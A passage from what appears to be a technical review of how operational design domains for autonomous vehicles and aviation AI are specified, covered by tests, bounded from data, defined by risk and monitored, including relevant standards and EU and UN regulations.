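No test combines rain, darkness and roadworks. A pairwise suite could likewise miss Canton Avenue's combination of slope, cobbles and ice. Three-way coverage would include that combination but require more tests, and it would still miss some combinations of four conditions.

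Whether this matters depends on how failures arise. According to *TestifAI* (2026), a paper on testing networks under several image disturbances at once, combinatorial testing assumes that most failures come from interactions among a small number of factors. This is reasonable for a program in which each "if" statement compares two or three variables. A neural network has no such statements, and thousands of pixels contribute to each of its answers, so the assumption needs separate evidence for networks.

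### Projection coverage

Cheng, Huang and Yasuoka (2018), in *Quantitative Projection Coverage for Testing ML-enabled Autonomous Systems*, adapted the idea to image data. Their *k*-projection coverage looks at *k* attributes at a time and ignores the rest. It is "quantitative" because an expert gives each value a weight, and the weights determine how many images each combination needs:

coverage = Σ min(*N_c*, *W_c*) / Σ *W_c*

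The sums run over every possible combination *c* of values of *k* attributes. *N_c* is the number of images with that combination and *W_c* is the number required, normally the product of the weights. Suppose an expert on the shuttle team gives rain a weight of 2, night a weight of 3, and dry weather and daylight a weight of 1 each:

| Conditions | Images required | Images in the set | Images that count |
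|---|---|---|---|
| Dry, day | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| Dry, night | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Rain, day | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Rain, night | 6 | 1 | 1 |

The set's 17 images include only 6 of the 12 required, so its coverage is 50%. Filming more dry days would not raise the score. The expert's weights partly correct the equal weighting in the ISO taxonomy, but they are only as good as the expert's judgement.

For a fixed *k*, the number of images required grows only polynomially with the number of attributes, instead of exponentially. Finding the best images to add is harder. Cheng and colleagues proved that even deciding whether one new image could raise three-way coverage by a given amount is NP-hard, which means that no known method stays fast on every large case. They pass the problem to an optimisation program. (Their own example with 20 attributes has 3,486,784,401 full combinations and 1,710 pairs. Those are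 the figures for three values per attribute, although their definitions give four.)

One trial applied the method to a camera that detects the car ahead. The domain had six attributes: three kinds of weather, plus two values each for the bend of the road, the number of lanes, the lane the car is in, a vehicle ahead and an oncoming vehicle. A one-lane road has no second lane to drive in, which leaves 72 full combinations and 69 pairs of values. The trial started with five images, and a program proposed six more, which a driving simulator rendered. The resulting 11 images covered every pair but at most 15% of the full combinations. The trial showed that a program can find and fill gaps in coverage, but it did not measure whether the new images exposed faults in a detector.

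### Planning a dataset and measuring its coverage

A team that has not yet collected its images can use the same list of attributes to plan what to collect. *Empowering the trustworthiness of ML-based critical systems through engineering activities* (Mattioli, Delaborde and colleagues, 2022) describes this step for Confiance.ai, a French research programme with industry. The engineers map the ODD to a dataset specification, which lists the attributes that describe each sample, the conditions under which the team collects it, and the rules for checking it. The team then has to vary its data along each attribute.

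Some of these dimensions are much easier to plan for than others. *Towards Safer Cities* (Kroth, Martinez and Peters, 2026) compared existing driving datasets with the ODD of a lorry in a city by matching the GPS track of each recording to roads on OpenStreetMap, a map that volunteers maintain. The nuScenes dataset, with 1,000 scenes from Boston and Singapore, contains four roundabouts, and TruckScenes, recorded from a lorry in Bavaria, contains ten. The map showed 33 roundabouts that lorries may use and 49 tram crossings within 10 kilometres of the centre of Darmstadt, so the team knew where to send its own lorry.

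Kroth and colleagues found that teams can plan well for roads and buildings and partly for weather, but have to catch traffic interactions and temporary changes such as roadworks when they happen. The conditions that are easiest to plan for are therefore the ones where planning helps a pedestrian detector least. For example, a map can't show where a child will step out between parked cars.

De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024), in *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database*, measured the coverage of a much larger collection. They used HighD, which contains more than 40,000 kilometres of driving that drones filmed at six places on German motorways, and extracted over 200,000 scenarios in ten categories, such as following a car that brakes. Their 18 tags describe nearby vehicles by type (car or lorry), position, relative speed and manoeuvre. They counted the scenarios for each of the 180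 combinations of tag and category. Every combination had at least ten, so coverage was 100% when they required ten examples of each, and it fell as they required more.

The 100% score applies only to those 18 tags, none of which concerns weather, light or road type. A motorway system's ODD would normally restrict all three, but the score would be the same if every scenario took place on a dry afternoon.

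De Gelder and colleagues also asked the reverse question, how much of the recorded driving the ten categories describe. About 75% of the moments in the data belonged to at least one scenario. In the rest, there was either no other vehicle or none doing anything on the list. They point out that adding the category "no leading vehicle" would bring the figure to 100%. That would require no new recordings, so a high score of this kind may mean only that the categories are broad.

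EASA, the European aviation regulator, expects the test data to cover the whole ODD of a learned component with the "necessary level of completeness and representativeness", but sets no figure for either. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) propose a strict reading of completeness in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*. They divide the range of each parameter into bands and require at least one test in every combination of bands, however unlikely, unless the combination is physically impossible or a safety analysis rules it out.

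One example is a system that advises pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft, with a database of 1.97 million records from simulated encounters. A large difference in altitude can shrink to nothing when the aircraft are a minute apart, but not when they are a few seconds apart, so the tests can leave out those combinations. Ruling out combinations this way cuts the space to be tested by about 60%, and a program then lists the remaining combinations that have no test. The method works because the parameters, such as relative altitude and climb rate, are themselves the network's inputs, which is not true of a network that receives camera images.

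### One passing test in a covered cell

A cell is one combination of attribute values, such as a town street in light rain at night. Counting a cell as covered after one test makes sense only if that test is informative about the rest of the cell.

In conventional software, one test can often stand for a range of inputs. *Outline of an Independent Systematic Blackbox Test for ML-based Systems* (Wiesbrock and Großmann, 2024) gives the example of a car's braking system, whose testers divide speed into bands such as 30 to 80 km/h. They assume that the result is the same anywhere in a band, so a test at 35 km/h also counts for 72 km/h. Testers call this assumption the uniformity hypothesis, and someone with access to the code can check it. If the program compares the speed only with 30 and 80, it follows the same path at 35 km/h as at 72 km/h.

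The attributes in the ODD reflect how the team sorts images, and the network may sort them quite differently. It can detect a woman in a yellow jacket and miss a man in a black coat even when every listed attribute is the same. Wiesbrock and Großmann therefore weaken the hypothesis to require only that every test within a cell have the same *probability* of failure. If the team expects dark clothing to make failure more likely, it should split the cell by clothing and check whether the tests within each new cell are equally likely to fail.

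Suppose the shuttle's network misses 10% of the pedestrians in one cell. A single randomly chosen image from that cell has a 90% chance of giving a correct result, and the cell then counts as covered. Even ten independent images all give correct results 35% of the time. The team needs 29 images to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one miss. Testing all 540 combinations of the six-attribute ODD described earlier at that rate takes 15,660 images, which is feasible, but 1.1 trillion combinations would take about 32 trillion images, which is not.

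Stefani and colleagues say that covering a cell is necessary for trusting the system but does not guarantee correct behaviour. They cite Voas's model of software faults, in which a test reveals a fault only if it runs the faulty code, the fault corrupts the program's state, and the corruption reaches the output. Covering a cell meets only the first condition.

Researchers have also tried to measure coverage inside the network by counting how many of its neurons a test set activates. *M³-Test* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about images, notes from earlier evaluations that increasing neuron coverage does not reliably improve the detection of defects. It instead scores a small test suite by how many of the failures in a complete library of tests the suite finds. This is a better measure, but it requires a complete library, which does not exist for a domain such as a town.

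### How often each condition occurs

The team can use statistics to make claims about untested inputs without testing every cell. Suppose the shuttle passes 3,000 independent tests without a failure. If its true failure rate were *p*, the chance of that result would be (1 − *p*)^3000, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.1%. The team can therefore state with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.1%, regardless of how many attributes the domain has.

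To support a claim about the failure rate, the tests have to be drawn at random from the conditions of actual use, in the proportions in which those conditions occur. An ODD that only lists permitted values does not give these proportions. For example, "Rainfall up to 10 mm/h" permits rain but does not specify whether it rains on one day in three or one in thirty. As in Pai's formula, the claim needs a probability distribution as well as a set of permitted conditions.

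*Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) keeps its training and test data close to a mix based on real driving: 52% urban roads, 36% motorways, 8% residential streets and 4% rural roads; 84% day, 9% night and 7% twilight; and 70% dry surfaces, 25% wet and 5% snow or ice.

If darkness were independent of snow and ice, 0.45% of that driving would be on snow or ice at night. A representative sample of 3,000 tests would contain about 14 such cases. If the system passes all 3,000, the upper bound on its overall failure rate is 0.1%, but the bound for snow or ice at night, based on 14 tests, is about 19%. The system could therefore meet its overall target and still be dangerous in those conditions.

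The 14 is a guess, because knowing that 9% of driving is at night and 5% is on snow or ice doesn't tell us how much the two overlap. The overlap could be anywhere from zero to 5% of driving, or 0 to 150 of the 3,000 tests. Ice is more common on winter nights, so the true figure is probably above 14.

Simulated tests can include every kind of scene that occurs in real driving but in the wrong proportions. *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (2026) compares scenes from the CARLA simulator with Argoverse, a collection of real recordings. One pattern, in which a vehicle pulls out of its lane at a junction involving four road users, makes up 8.2% of the real scenes but only 0.3% of the simulated ones. This difference would not be visible in a checklist that records only whether each pattern is present.

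In a companion paper on representativeness, Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems*, measure such mismatches with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

*D* = Σ *P*(*x*) ln(*P*(*x*) / *Q*(*x*))

Here *P*(*x*) is how often condition *x* should occur and *Q*(*x*) is its share of the test data. *D* is zero when the two match. The team suggests treating values below 0.05 as excellent and values of 0.5 or more as a failure, though these limits are its own guidance and not EASA's. In the earlier example of the shuttle in midwinter, half of the service ran after dark but only a tenth of the test images were taken at night, so the test set fails with *D* = 0.51.

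Stefani and colleagues take the target frequencies from real-world data where available, and otherwise from simulations, physical assumptions or experts, in that order. They first compare the test set with these targets one parameter at a time, so a set with the right shares of night images and wet images passes this step even if it has no images of wet nights. They then check pairs of parameters, which would show if wet nights were missing entirely, but not if there were too few.

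### Combinatorial and representative tests compared

Wiesbrock and Großmann tested how much the choice of test set changes the result. They trained a network on PETA, a collection of pedestrian images labelled by attribute, and drew test sets from the same images in several ways. The developer's accuracy figure was about 95.5%. Test sets that gave every combination of attributes equal weight produced significantly different figures. Sets that matched the frequency of each attribute came closer, and sets that also matched the dependencies between attributes came closer still. In a separate trial with an object detector, test sets for two-, three- and four-way coverage also did not reproduce the developer's figure.

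They conclude that a purely combinatorial approach is inadequate for evaluating a network. This is right for estimating accuracy, but testers use combinatorial testing to find failures, and a test set full of rare conditions helps them do that. The reference figure also came from the developer, and the team drew its test sets from the training images. The experiment therefore shows that results from representative tests match the developer's figure, but not that either would be accurate for a real street.

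A team can get both benefits by testing every cell and then weighting the results. If φᵢ is how often cell *i* occurs in use and μᵢ is the failure rate measured there, the overall failure rate is

μ = Σ φᵢ μᵢ

The team can then test icy nights a thousand times without distorting the total. The number of tests needed depends on how precise each μᵢ has to be. Wiesbrock and Großmann calculate that confirming a failure rate of 5% to within half a percentage point takes 9,326 tests in a single cell, even if the team accepts a 20% risk of each kind of wrong verdict. For 540 cells, that would be about five million tests. They recommend running most of the tests in cells that are common or whose results vary, so that the total is precise even though the estimates for many individual cells are not.

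### A domain with probabilities attached

All these methods require the frequencies φᵢ, but few ODDs include them. In the technical report *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, Wiesbrock (2026) proposes adding them to the domain description to form a "probabilistically extended ontology" (PEON). An ontology is a structured list of the things in a domain with their properties and relations, and a PEON adds the probability of every combination.

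Wiesbrock's first example shows the same effect as the shuttle's night images. A network that tells dogs from cats is right for 85% of dogs and 95% of cats. Its measured accuracy is therefore 86% on a test set with nine dogs for every cat, and 94% on one with nine cats for every dog. Weighting the dog and cat accuracies from either test set by Germany's ratio of about three dogs to four cats gives 90.7%.

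Nobody could type in a probability for each of a trillion combinations. The modeller instead gives the frequency of each attribute separately, for example from weather records, and then describes how the attributes depend on one another. An algorithm works out the joint probabilities. Suppose it is cold 30% of the time and snows 5% of the time, and the modeller adds the rule that it never snows when it is warm:

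| | Snow | No snow | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold | 5% | 25% | 30% |
| Warm | 0% | 70% | 70% |
| Total | 5% | 95% | 100% |

Here the rule determines every entry in the table. Without it, treating the attributes as independent would put snow on warm days 3.5% of the time. With larger tables, many sets of probabilities fit the same totals, so the modeller supplies a rough function, such as a curve of temperature over the day, and the algorithm picks the set closest to that function. The modeller can also add random noise, so that an occasional noon is cold.

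The main example is a driverless train. The model randomly selects a type of line, then three to seven sections of track, with long, gentle curves more likely on a high-speed line. It adds weather, signals, stations and roads that cross the track. Each selection is at first abstract, such as "short, curved, left", and the program then picks exact lengths and radii from the ranges assigned to those words. The AI-LOK research project used a rudimentary model of this kind to produce prototype tests for an object detector, and simulators turned those tests into images.

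The proposal's best feature may be that it makes the assumptions explicit. A customer who knows the line can look at the model and object that fog is far more common in the valley. The team can also reuse old results by sorting its existing tests into the model's classes and weighting them, provided every class with a real chance of occurring has some tests.

Wiesbrock also shows why an average is not enough. Suppose a detector may miss at most one person in 100 million. It misses one light-skinned person in 10 billion but one dark-skinned person in 50 million, and the two groups are equally common. The average just about meets the requirement, but the rate for dark-skinned people is twice the limit. Wiesbrock proposes setting the limit for each group and drawing a separate sample from the model for each. The same remedy works for icy nights, provided someone specifies them as a group.

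Wiesbrock has not yet tried the method in depth on a concrete AI system or compared it with conventional testing, and names both as the next step. The example uses placeholders for several frequencies and omits that drivers slow down as they approach a level crossing. When records give only the totals for each attribute, the modeller chooses a function to derive the joint probabilities, so the estimated frequency of icy nights, for example, could still be wrong. The method assigns no probability to conditions missing from the ontology. Wiesbrock also concedes that it is hardly possible in practice to refine the classes systematically until every test in a class is equally likely to fail.

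The number of tests needed is a further obstacle. Wiesbrock mentions a requirement to detect 99.9999% of people on the tracks. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about three million independent tests, each with a person in the picture, and no misses. Wiesbrock suggests simulating test cases, but the statistical claim would then cover only simulated people, and the team would need separate evidence that the network performs the same on real people.

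A coverage percentage therefore cannot support the fourth premise without data on how often each cell occurs in operation and repeated tests in the cells that matter. If the town extends the shuttle's hours from six in the evening to midnight, the conditions the ODD permits and the coverage score stay the same, but those conditions occur at different frequencies, so the old estimate of the failure rate no longer applies.

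## Drawing the boundary from data instead of from expert lists

In the methods described so far, engineers write the ODD first and then collect data to match it. They can also start by recording operation as rows of numbers, such as speed, rain and visibility, and then have a program compute the region that the rows occupy. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026) at the German Aerospace Center describe such a method in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*. They start from data because experts can often state the range of one parameter but not how several parameters depend on each other. For instance, an aircraft's landing speed varies with the weather, and hardly anyone could write down that relation for every combination of wind and visibility.

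### Boxes and hulls

The simplest region is a box, which runs from the lowest to the highest recorded value of each parameter. Suppose the town shuttle's operator lets it drive at up to 30 km/h when visibility is at least 100 metres and at up to 10 km/h in thicker fog, and suspends the service below 50 metres. After a year, the logs contain visibilities from 50 to 1,000 metres and speeds from 0 to 30 km/h. The box therefore includes driving at 30 km/h with 50 metres of visibility, which the shuttle has never done.

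A convex hull is tighter. It is the smallest shape without dents or holes that contains every record, like a rubber band stretched around the points on a graph. The hull excludes the corner at 30 km/h and 50 metres. But its edge runs straight from the record at 10 km/h and 50 metres to the one at 30 km/h and 100 metres, so it includes 20 km/h at 75 metres, twice the highest speed logged at that visibility.

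An engineer who knows the operator's rule can write it as two boxes joined by "or". Christensen and colleagues accept flat-sided shapes like this for ODDs that experts write. A program that computes a single convex hull from the records alone also includes conditions outside both boxes, which the rule excludes.

### The kernel method

The alternative is to give each record a small region of its own and join the regions together. Each record that the program keeps becomes an anchor point. A function known as a kernel then scores how close a new situation is to that anchor, from 1 at the anchor itself down towards 0 far away. With one parameter, this local affinity is

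α_i(*x*) = exp(−(*x* − *x_i*)² / 2σ_i²)

where *x_i* is the anchor and σ_i is its width. With several parameters, each has its own width, and the scaled squared distances add up. The overall affinity combines the scores for all *N* anchors:

α(*x*) = 1 − (1 − α₁(*x*)) × (1 − α₂(*x*)) × … × (1 − α_N(*x*))

This is also the formula for the chance that at least one of several independent events happens, so several anchors at a moderate distance can together produce a high overall affinity. A situation is inside the ODD if its overall affinity reaches a threshold.

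Suppose the shuttle has only two rain records, at 0 and 4 mm/h, each with a width of 2, and the threshold is 0.5:

| Rain reading | Affinity to the anchor at 0 | Affinity to the anchor at 4 | Overall affinity | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 mm/h | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.85 | Inside |
| 6 mm/h | 0.01 | 0.61 | 0.61 | Inside |
| 8 mm/h | 0.0003 | 0.14 | 0.14 | Outside |

The reading of 6 mm/h is inside the ODD, which extends to about 6.4 mm/h, although the shuttle has no record of rain above 4 mm/h. A width of 1 would lower that limit to about 5.2 mm/h, but a reading of 2 mm/h would then score only 0.25, leaving a gap in the middle of the ODD.

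Christensen and colleagues compute the widths from the data. Their program, autoSAFE, rescales the parameters so that the choice of units doesn't affect the result. It also merges records that fall within the same step of the recording resolution, since otherwise an hour parked at the station would look like dense evidence. It then finds the distance from each anchor to its nearest neighbour and takes the median as the typical gap. The greatest width is this gap times √(ln *N*), where *N* is the number of anchors, or about 2.6 gaps for 1,000 anchors. Anchors in crowded areas get close to that width, while isolated ones get much less. With one parameter, an anchor five typical gaps from its neighbour gets about 8% of the greatest width. This is cautious, because a single drive through a cloudburst adds very little to the ODD.

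The team sets the threshold using held-back records. It first decides what share of valid situations it is willing to exclude wrongly, say 10%. With 99 held-back records, the program sorts their scores and uses the tenth lowest as the threshold. A future valid record then has at most a 10% chance of falling below it, provided that it comes from the same mix of conditions as the held-back records. This method does not guarantee a limit on how many unsuitable situations the region admits.

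### Known outside points

The team may also have records of situations that must stay outside the boundary. Suppose the shuttle's detector failed in rain of 6 mm/h. That point scores 0.61, but the team wants every known outside point to score at most 0.1. The program picks the outside point with the highest score, finds the anchor that contributes most to it (here the one at 4 mm/h), shrinks that anchor's kernel, and repeats until all the outside points meet the limit.

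If each step halves the squared width, three steps reduce the width at 4 mm/h from 2 to about 0.7, and the reading of 6 mm/h then scores about 0.03. The upper end of the ODD moves from 6.4 to about 4.9 mm/h, so a reading of 5 mm/h is now outside too, although nobody has reported a failure there.

Christensen and colleagues prove that this procedure always finishes. They ran it in 72 configurations on two artificial regions, and every run met the limit, in zero to 32,551 steps. The procedure also excluded at most 5% of the valid test points that had been inside. It controls the score only at the recorded outside points, so an unrecorded dangerous condition can remain inside.

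### Tests on artificial regions

To measure accuracy, the team drew regions with known boundaries, placed 1,000 anchors in each, and compared the kernel region at a threshold of 0.5 with the convex hull. Overlap is the area shared by the computed and true regions divided by the area covered by either, so 1 is a perfect match.

| True region | Overlap, kernels | Overlap, hull | Mean distance of wrongly admitted points from the true boundary, kernels | The same, hull |
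|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | 0.892 | 0.898 | 0.144 | 0.358 |
| Two separate discs | 0.855 | 0.488 | 0.107 | 1.043 |
| Banana | 0.775 | 0.338 | 0.113 | 1.311 |

The hull does slightly better on the ring because the hole takes up only a sixteenth of the disc. But it includes the entire hole, while the kernel region's errors form a thin border along the edges. The hull is clearly unsuitable for the other two shapes.

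A hull is a weak baseline, and established statistical methods for outlining a cloud of points did about as well as the kernels or slightly better. On the banana, for example, ordinary kernel density estimation scored 0.986 on a measure of how well a method ranks inside points above outside ones, while autoSAFE scored 0.970. Christensen and colleagues do not claim greater accuracy, but argue that a certifier needs other properties, such as a region that does not depend on the order of the records. When they shuffled the records, the scores changed only by rounding errors.

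The fixed threshold of 0.5 worked much worse with five parameters than with two. The kernel region admitted 86% of the test points that lay outside the true region. With more parameters, many more anchors lie within a few typical gaps of any point, and their small contributions add up. Setting the threshold from held-back records largely fixes this. In a separate trial that included the five-parameter region, this method excluded at least 93.6% of outside points. The rain example uses 0.5 because it keeps the arithmetic simple, and the value is not a recommended threshold.

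### The aviation case

The team then studied two experimental systems that advise pilots how to avoid another aircraft, one by climbing or descending and the other by turning. It had 622,110 recorded states for the vertical system and 385,925 for the horizontal one. Earlier researchers had defined a box-shaped ODD for each system. The vertical box, for example, includes altitude differences of up to 3,000 feet either way and times of up to 40 seconds until the aircraft are closest.

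On a million test points per system, more than 99% of the points the kernel region admitted were inside the known box. But with the 10% budget for wrongly excluded records, the region contained only 59% of the test points inside the vertical box and 46% of those inside the horizontal one. Christensen and colleagues attribute this low coverage to large parts of the boxes containing no recorded states, and do not count it as an error in the reconstruction.

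That is fair if the aim is to outline the records, but the method missed around half of the ODD that the designers intended. A simple box from the lowest to the highest recorded values would probably have come closer, provided the records reach the ends of each range.

A further trial better tested what kernels are for. The team cut a hole in the vertical data by treating all 62,192 states with an altitude difference of at most 300 feet and at most 8 seconds to go as outside. The convex hull admitted 54.7% of held-out points from the hole. The kernel region admitted 4.2% when built without any outside points and 0.55% after the program used outside points to shrink kernels.

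### What the convergence proof assumes

Christensen and colleagues also prove that, as the number of anchors grows, the volume on which the kernel region and the true region disagree shrinks to zero. The proof assumes that

- the anchors are independent and spread uniformly over the true region;
- the true region is bounded and has a reasonably regular edge, without infinitely sharp spikes;
- there are at least two parameters (so the rain example is not covered);
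- the program sets the widths by its own rule and makes no adjustment for outside points.

Road data badly violate the first assumption. Records taken a second apart are nearly identical, and uniform sampling would require as many records of heavy rain as of an equally wide band of drizzle. The proof also doesn't establish how many records are enough. The typical gap between anchors shrinks in proportion to *N* to the power −1/*n*, where *n* is the number of parameters. Halving the gap therefore takes 4 times as many anchors with two parameters, 128 times as many with seven, and about a million times as many with 20.

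### Somebody still chooses the parameters

The method works on a short list of numbers, four for the vertical system and seven for the horizontal one, and not on images. For these systems, the numbers are the network's own inputs, so the region bounds the inputs directly. The shuttle's pedestrian detector receives pixels. A region in rain, light and speed would leave it with the same gap as a written ODD, and the mirrored shop front would still be inside because no column in the log records reflections. (The team deliberately left out neural networks that detect unfamiliar inputs, on the grounds that such a detector would need an ODD of its own.)

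The parameters also need a meaningful distance between their values. The horizontal system records the other aircraft's bearing from −180 to 180 degrees, and the program treats −179 and 179 as far apart although they differ by only 2 degrees. The problem is worse for road types. If an engineer codes town streets as 1, rural roads as 2 and motorways as 3, records from town streets and motorways can raise the score of rural roads even if nobody has driven on them.

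### Where the system has been and where it is safe

The main objection to this approach is that a region drawn around records shows where the system has operated, which may not be where it is safe. If the shuttle drives over wet leaves every autumn and nearly slides into the kerb each time, the ODD will include those conditions because the records of them are dense. It will exclude a wide, dry, empty street where the shuttle has never driven.

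Drawing the ODD from data can also make testing circular. The team is supposed to use the ODD to decide which data to collect. If it draws the ODD around the data it already has and tests on more data from the same source, the tests will appear to cover the ODD well, however narrow the collection was. A new shuttle has no driving records of its own, so the team would have to use a human driver's records, and a person's ability to drive somewhere is weak evidence that the shuttle can.

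Christensen and colleagues concede most of this. They acknowledge that unsafe conditions in the records stay inside the region and that valid conditions missing from the records stay outside. They also drew their test points from the same processes as the anchors, and did not examine what happens when operation differs from development or when records are mislabeled. They reply that showing safety within the ODD is a separate task, which other standards address, and that the computed region is one reproducible piece of evidence in a wider safety case. They want it to support experts, especially where expertise is scarce, and not to replace them.

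They can also point to the outside records, which let a team remove conditions known to be dangerous. But somebody has to recognise and label the danger first, so the method still relies on experts.

The modest version of their claim holds up well, and a boundary drawn from data is probably most useful for comparison with the written ODD. If the shuttle's written ODD permits rain at night and the kernel region has no anchors there, the team has found a gap in its data. Records outside the written ODD are just as informative, which is why Kaakai and colleagues separate the ODD "as specified" from the ODD "as operated". A program that draws the boundary from data would include flights such as their fast cargo take-offs without flagging them, whereas an engineer who compares the two domains has to ask whether the component was meant to handle them.

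### An ODD defined by assessed risk

Another way to answer the objection is to measure the system's performance and keep only the conditions in which the risk is acceptable. Lee and colleagues describe this in a patent, *System, device and method of identifying and updating the operational design domain*. They criticise the usual practice, in which a company marks out an area for business reasons, tests there with a safety driver, and then claims the whole area as its ODD, no matter how often the driver had to intervene.

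Their method starts with a proposed map and a range of weather. A survey vehicle or a simulator establishes what kinds of object occur on each stretch of road. The team then evaluates the driving system on recorded or simulated data for each stretch in each kind of weather, and calculates

risk = Σ severity × exposure × likelihood of failure

where the sum runs over types of object. Severity is the expected loss if the system fails to react properly, in money for example, and exposure is how common the object is. The program removes combinations of road and weather until the rest are below a chosen limit. One street might stay in the ODD in light rain while a motorway stays in only when it is dry.

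Suppose the limit is €1 per trip, only pedestrians count, and exposure is the average number of pedestrians on a trip:

| Road and weather | Severity | Exposure | Likelihood of failure | Risk per trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Station street, dry | €2 million | 3 | 1 in 10 million | €0.60 |
| Station street, rain | €2 million | 3 | 1 in 1 million | €6.00 |
| Motorway, dry | €2 million | 0.001 | 1 in 10,000 | €0.20 |

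Station street is in the ODD only when it is dry. The motorway is also in the ODD, although the system is a thousand times as likely to fail when it encounters a pedestrian there as on the dry street. The patent allows this, which makes sense for an insurer, but a test engineer can no longer assume that the pedestrian detector works inside the ODD.

The ODD is also now a result of testing, so it cannot serve as the fixed boundary for the same tests. If the team removes every combination in which the system does badly, the remaining results will look good partly because of that selection, so the team needs fresh data to confirm them. Estimating the likelihoods also takes a lot of data. Showing a failure rate below 1 in 10 million with 95% confidence takes about 30 million independent encounters without a failure, all on that one street in that one kind of weather.

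*Autonomous Vehicle Safety Assessment with Fully Quantified ODDs* (Smart and Stetson, 2021) takes a related approach, adding up the risks of the scenarios that make up an ODD. One advantage of using scenarios rather than objects is that they distinguish a pedestrian who steps out from behind a van from one who waits at a crossing. The paper's claim that an ODD quantified this way is free of subjective assumptions seems too strong, because someone still has to choose the scenarios and put a value on each kind of harm.

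### An ODD learned for a monitor

A risk map helps a moving vehicle only if the vehicle can identify its current conditions. In the doctoral thesis *Operational Design Domain Monitoring and Augmentation for Autonomous Driving* (2022), Sun argues that existing work does not quantify the ODD or offer a general way to monitor systems that learn. In *Formal Analysis of AI-Based Autonomy* (2021), Torfah, Junges and colleagues start from the monitor and learn a boundary that it can check.

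Their example is TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing network that uses camera images to estimate how far a taxiing aircraft is from the runway's centreline. A controller uses that estimate to steer. The requirement applies to the aircraft rather than the network. The aircraft must not be more than 2.5 metres from the centreline for more than ten time steps.

Torfah and colleagues first describe the possible surroundings in a small program. Their taxiing scenario varies the time from 6 am to 6 pm, includes rain in a third of runs, and starts the aircraft up to 8 metres to either side of the line. A flight simulator runs scenarios sampled from this program. They cut each run into short segments and label each segment by whether the requirement still holds a set number of steps later. This number of steps, the prediction horizon, should leave enough time for a fallback, such as handing control to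 a person. A learning algorithm then finds a rule that predicts the label.

The rule may use only what the aircraft can measure reliably in operation. The team therefore suggests time of day and weather as inputs, and advises against the camera images and the network's own estimates, because the monitor is meant to catch cases where those go wrong. Segments matter because a short patch of skid marks may disturb the network only briefly, while a long one could lead the aircraft off the runway.

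A later formal definition from the same line of work is very strict. As *Learning Predictive Monitors for Autonomous Vehicles Using Binary Decision Trees* (Cluitmans, 2025) restates it, a sequence of observations is inside the ODD only if, in every run that could have produced it, every continuation up to the horizon meets the requirement. If "noon, light rain" fits a thousand runs and one of them can violate the requirement within the horizon, that observation is outside the ODD. On a town street, where a child might run out at any moment, hardly anything would be inside. A learned monitor can therefore only approximate this set, and in practice has to accept some risk.

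This approach addresses the safety objection more directly than the kernels do, because the labels record whether the aircraft stayed near the line, not just whether it had operated in those conditions. But the labels come from a simulator that covers only the conditions someone described, so this approach would miss the mirrored shop front unless someone had already thought of mirrors.

Cluitmans tried the method on a simulated car that has to avoid a parked one, with decision trees as monitors. The thesis reports both how often the car still broke the requirement and how often the monitor raised an alarm, because a monitor that always raised one would prevent every crash by never letting the car drive. In simple scenarios, the trees allowed very few crashes and the alarm rate was stable. In more complex scenarios, which still involved only two cars, the trees overfitted. They learned chance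 features of the training runs and raised far more alarms than the number of crashes justified.

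## Detecting an exit by measuring the operating conditions

The fifth premise is that the system can detect an ODD exit early enough to reach a minimal risk condition. The most direct method is to measure each attribute during the trip and compare it with the written ODD. A program can easily do the comparison, as the parking example showed, but measuring the attributes is harder.

### Monitoring in the ODD standards

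Khastgir's PAS 1883:2020 states that an ADS "shall monitor itself and the ODD attributes" while it drives, but its scope clause excludes monitoring requirements. The ADS therefore has to monitor rainfall, for example, but the document doesn't set the accuracy, sampling rate or warning time.

ISO's 2022 draft required the system to perceive the operating environment, using the words "shall perceive". In the published standard, ISO changed this to "will perceive", which describes expected behaviour without requiring it. The published scope also excludes monitoring requirements. BSI kept this exclusion in the draft scope of its 2025 guide, but also promised guidance there to support monitoring.

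The published ISO text keeps two related requirements. First, the ADS or the dispatcher (the person who sends vehicles out) must be able to compare the ODD with current conditions. A dispatcher with a good weather report might meet this requirement. Second, whoever writes the ODD must define its attributes so that the ADS can determine whether it is still inside the ODD.

The second requirement applies before the vehicle drives. If the town shuttle's ODD excludes ice and the shuttle cannot recognise ice, the ODD is faulty. The manufacturer has to add a sensor or replace "no ice" with a condition the shuttle can measure, such as a road temperature above 3 °C.

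### Duties in law

EU Regulation 2022/1426 governs the approval of fully automated vehicles. Its Annex II requires the automated driving system (ADS) to recognise the conditions and limits of its operational design domain (ODD), respond when one or more conditions no longer hold, and anticipate exits. The manufacturer sets the limits. When the ADS reaches one, it must bring the vehicle to a minimal risk condition and warn the operator, if there is one.

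The annex names seven conditions that the ADS has to recognise:

- rain and snow
- time of day
- light intensity
- fog and mist
- road and lane markings
- road category
- geographical area, where applicable

The list is open, but its gaps matter. It includes falling snow but not snow on the ground, so it has the same hole as a shuttle ODD that excludes only snowfall. It also omits traffic density. (Elsewhere, the annex requires the ADS to detect pedestrians and other road users, but as part of driving and not as a condition of the ODD.)

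The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers automated lane keeping by Level 3 motorway systems at up to 130 km/h, on roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists with a physical barrier between directions. According to the definition that DGITM quotes, the manufacturer defines the ODD within those limits. The regulation separates planned events, such as the motorway exit on the driver's route, from unplanned ones, such as roadworks, bad weather, missing lane markings or a load falling from a truck. In both cases, the system must issue a transition demand, which asks the driver to take over. If the driver does not respond, the system performs a minimum risk manoeuvre.

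The UN also has broader rules for automated driving, but the binding version is not yet in force. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that the UN's vehicle standards forum had approved them, and Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) gives the date as 24 June. A United Nations notice (2026), dated 30 July, gave the countries that apply UN vehicle regulations six months to object to the draft, provisionally numbered 185. Unless more than a fifth of them object, it takes effect when that period ends in late January 2027.

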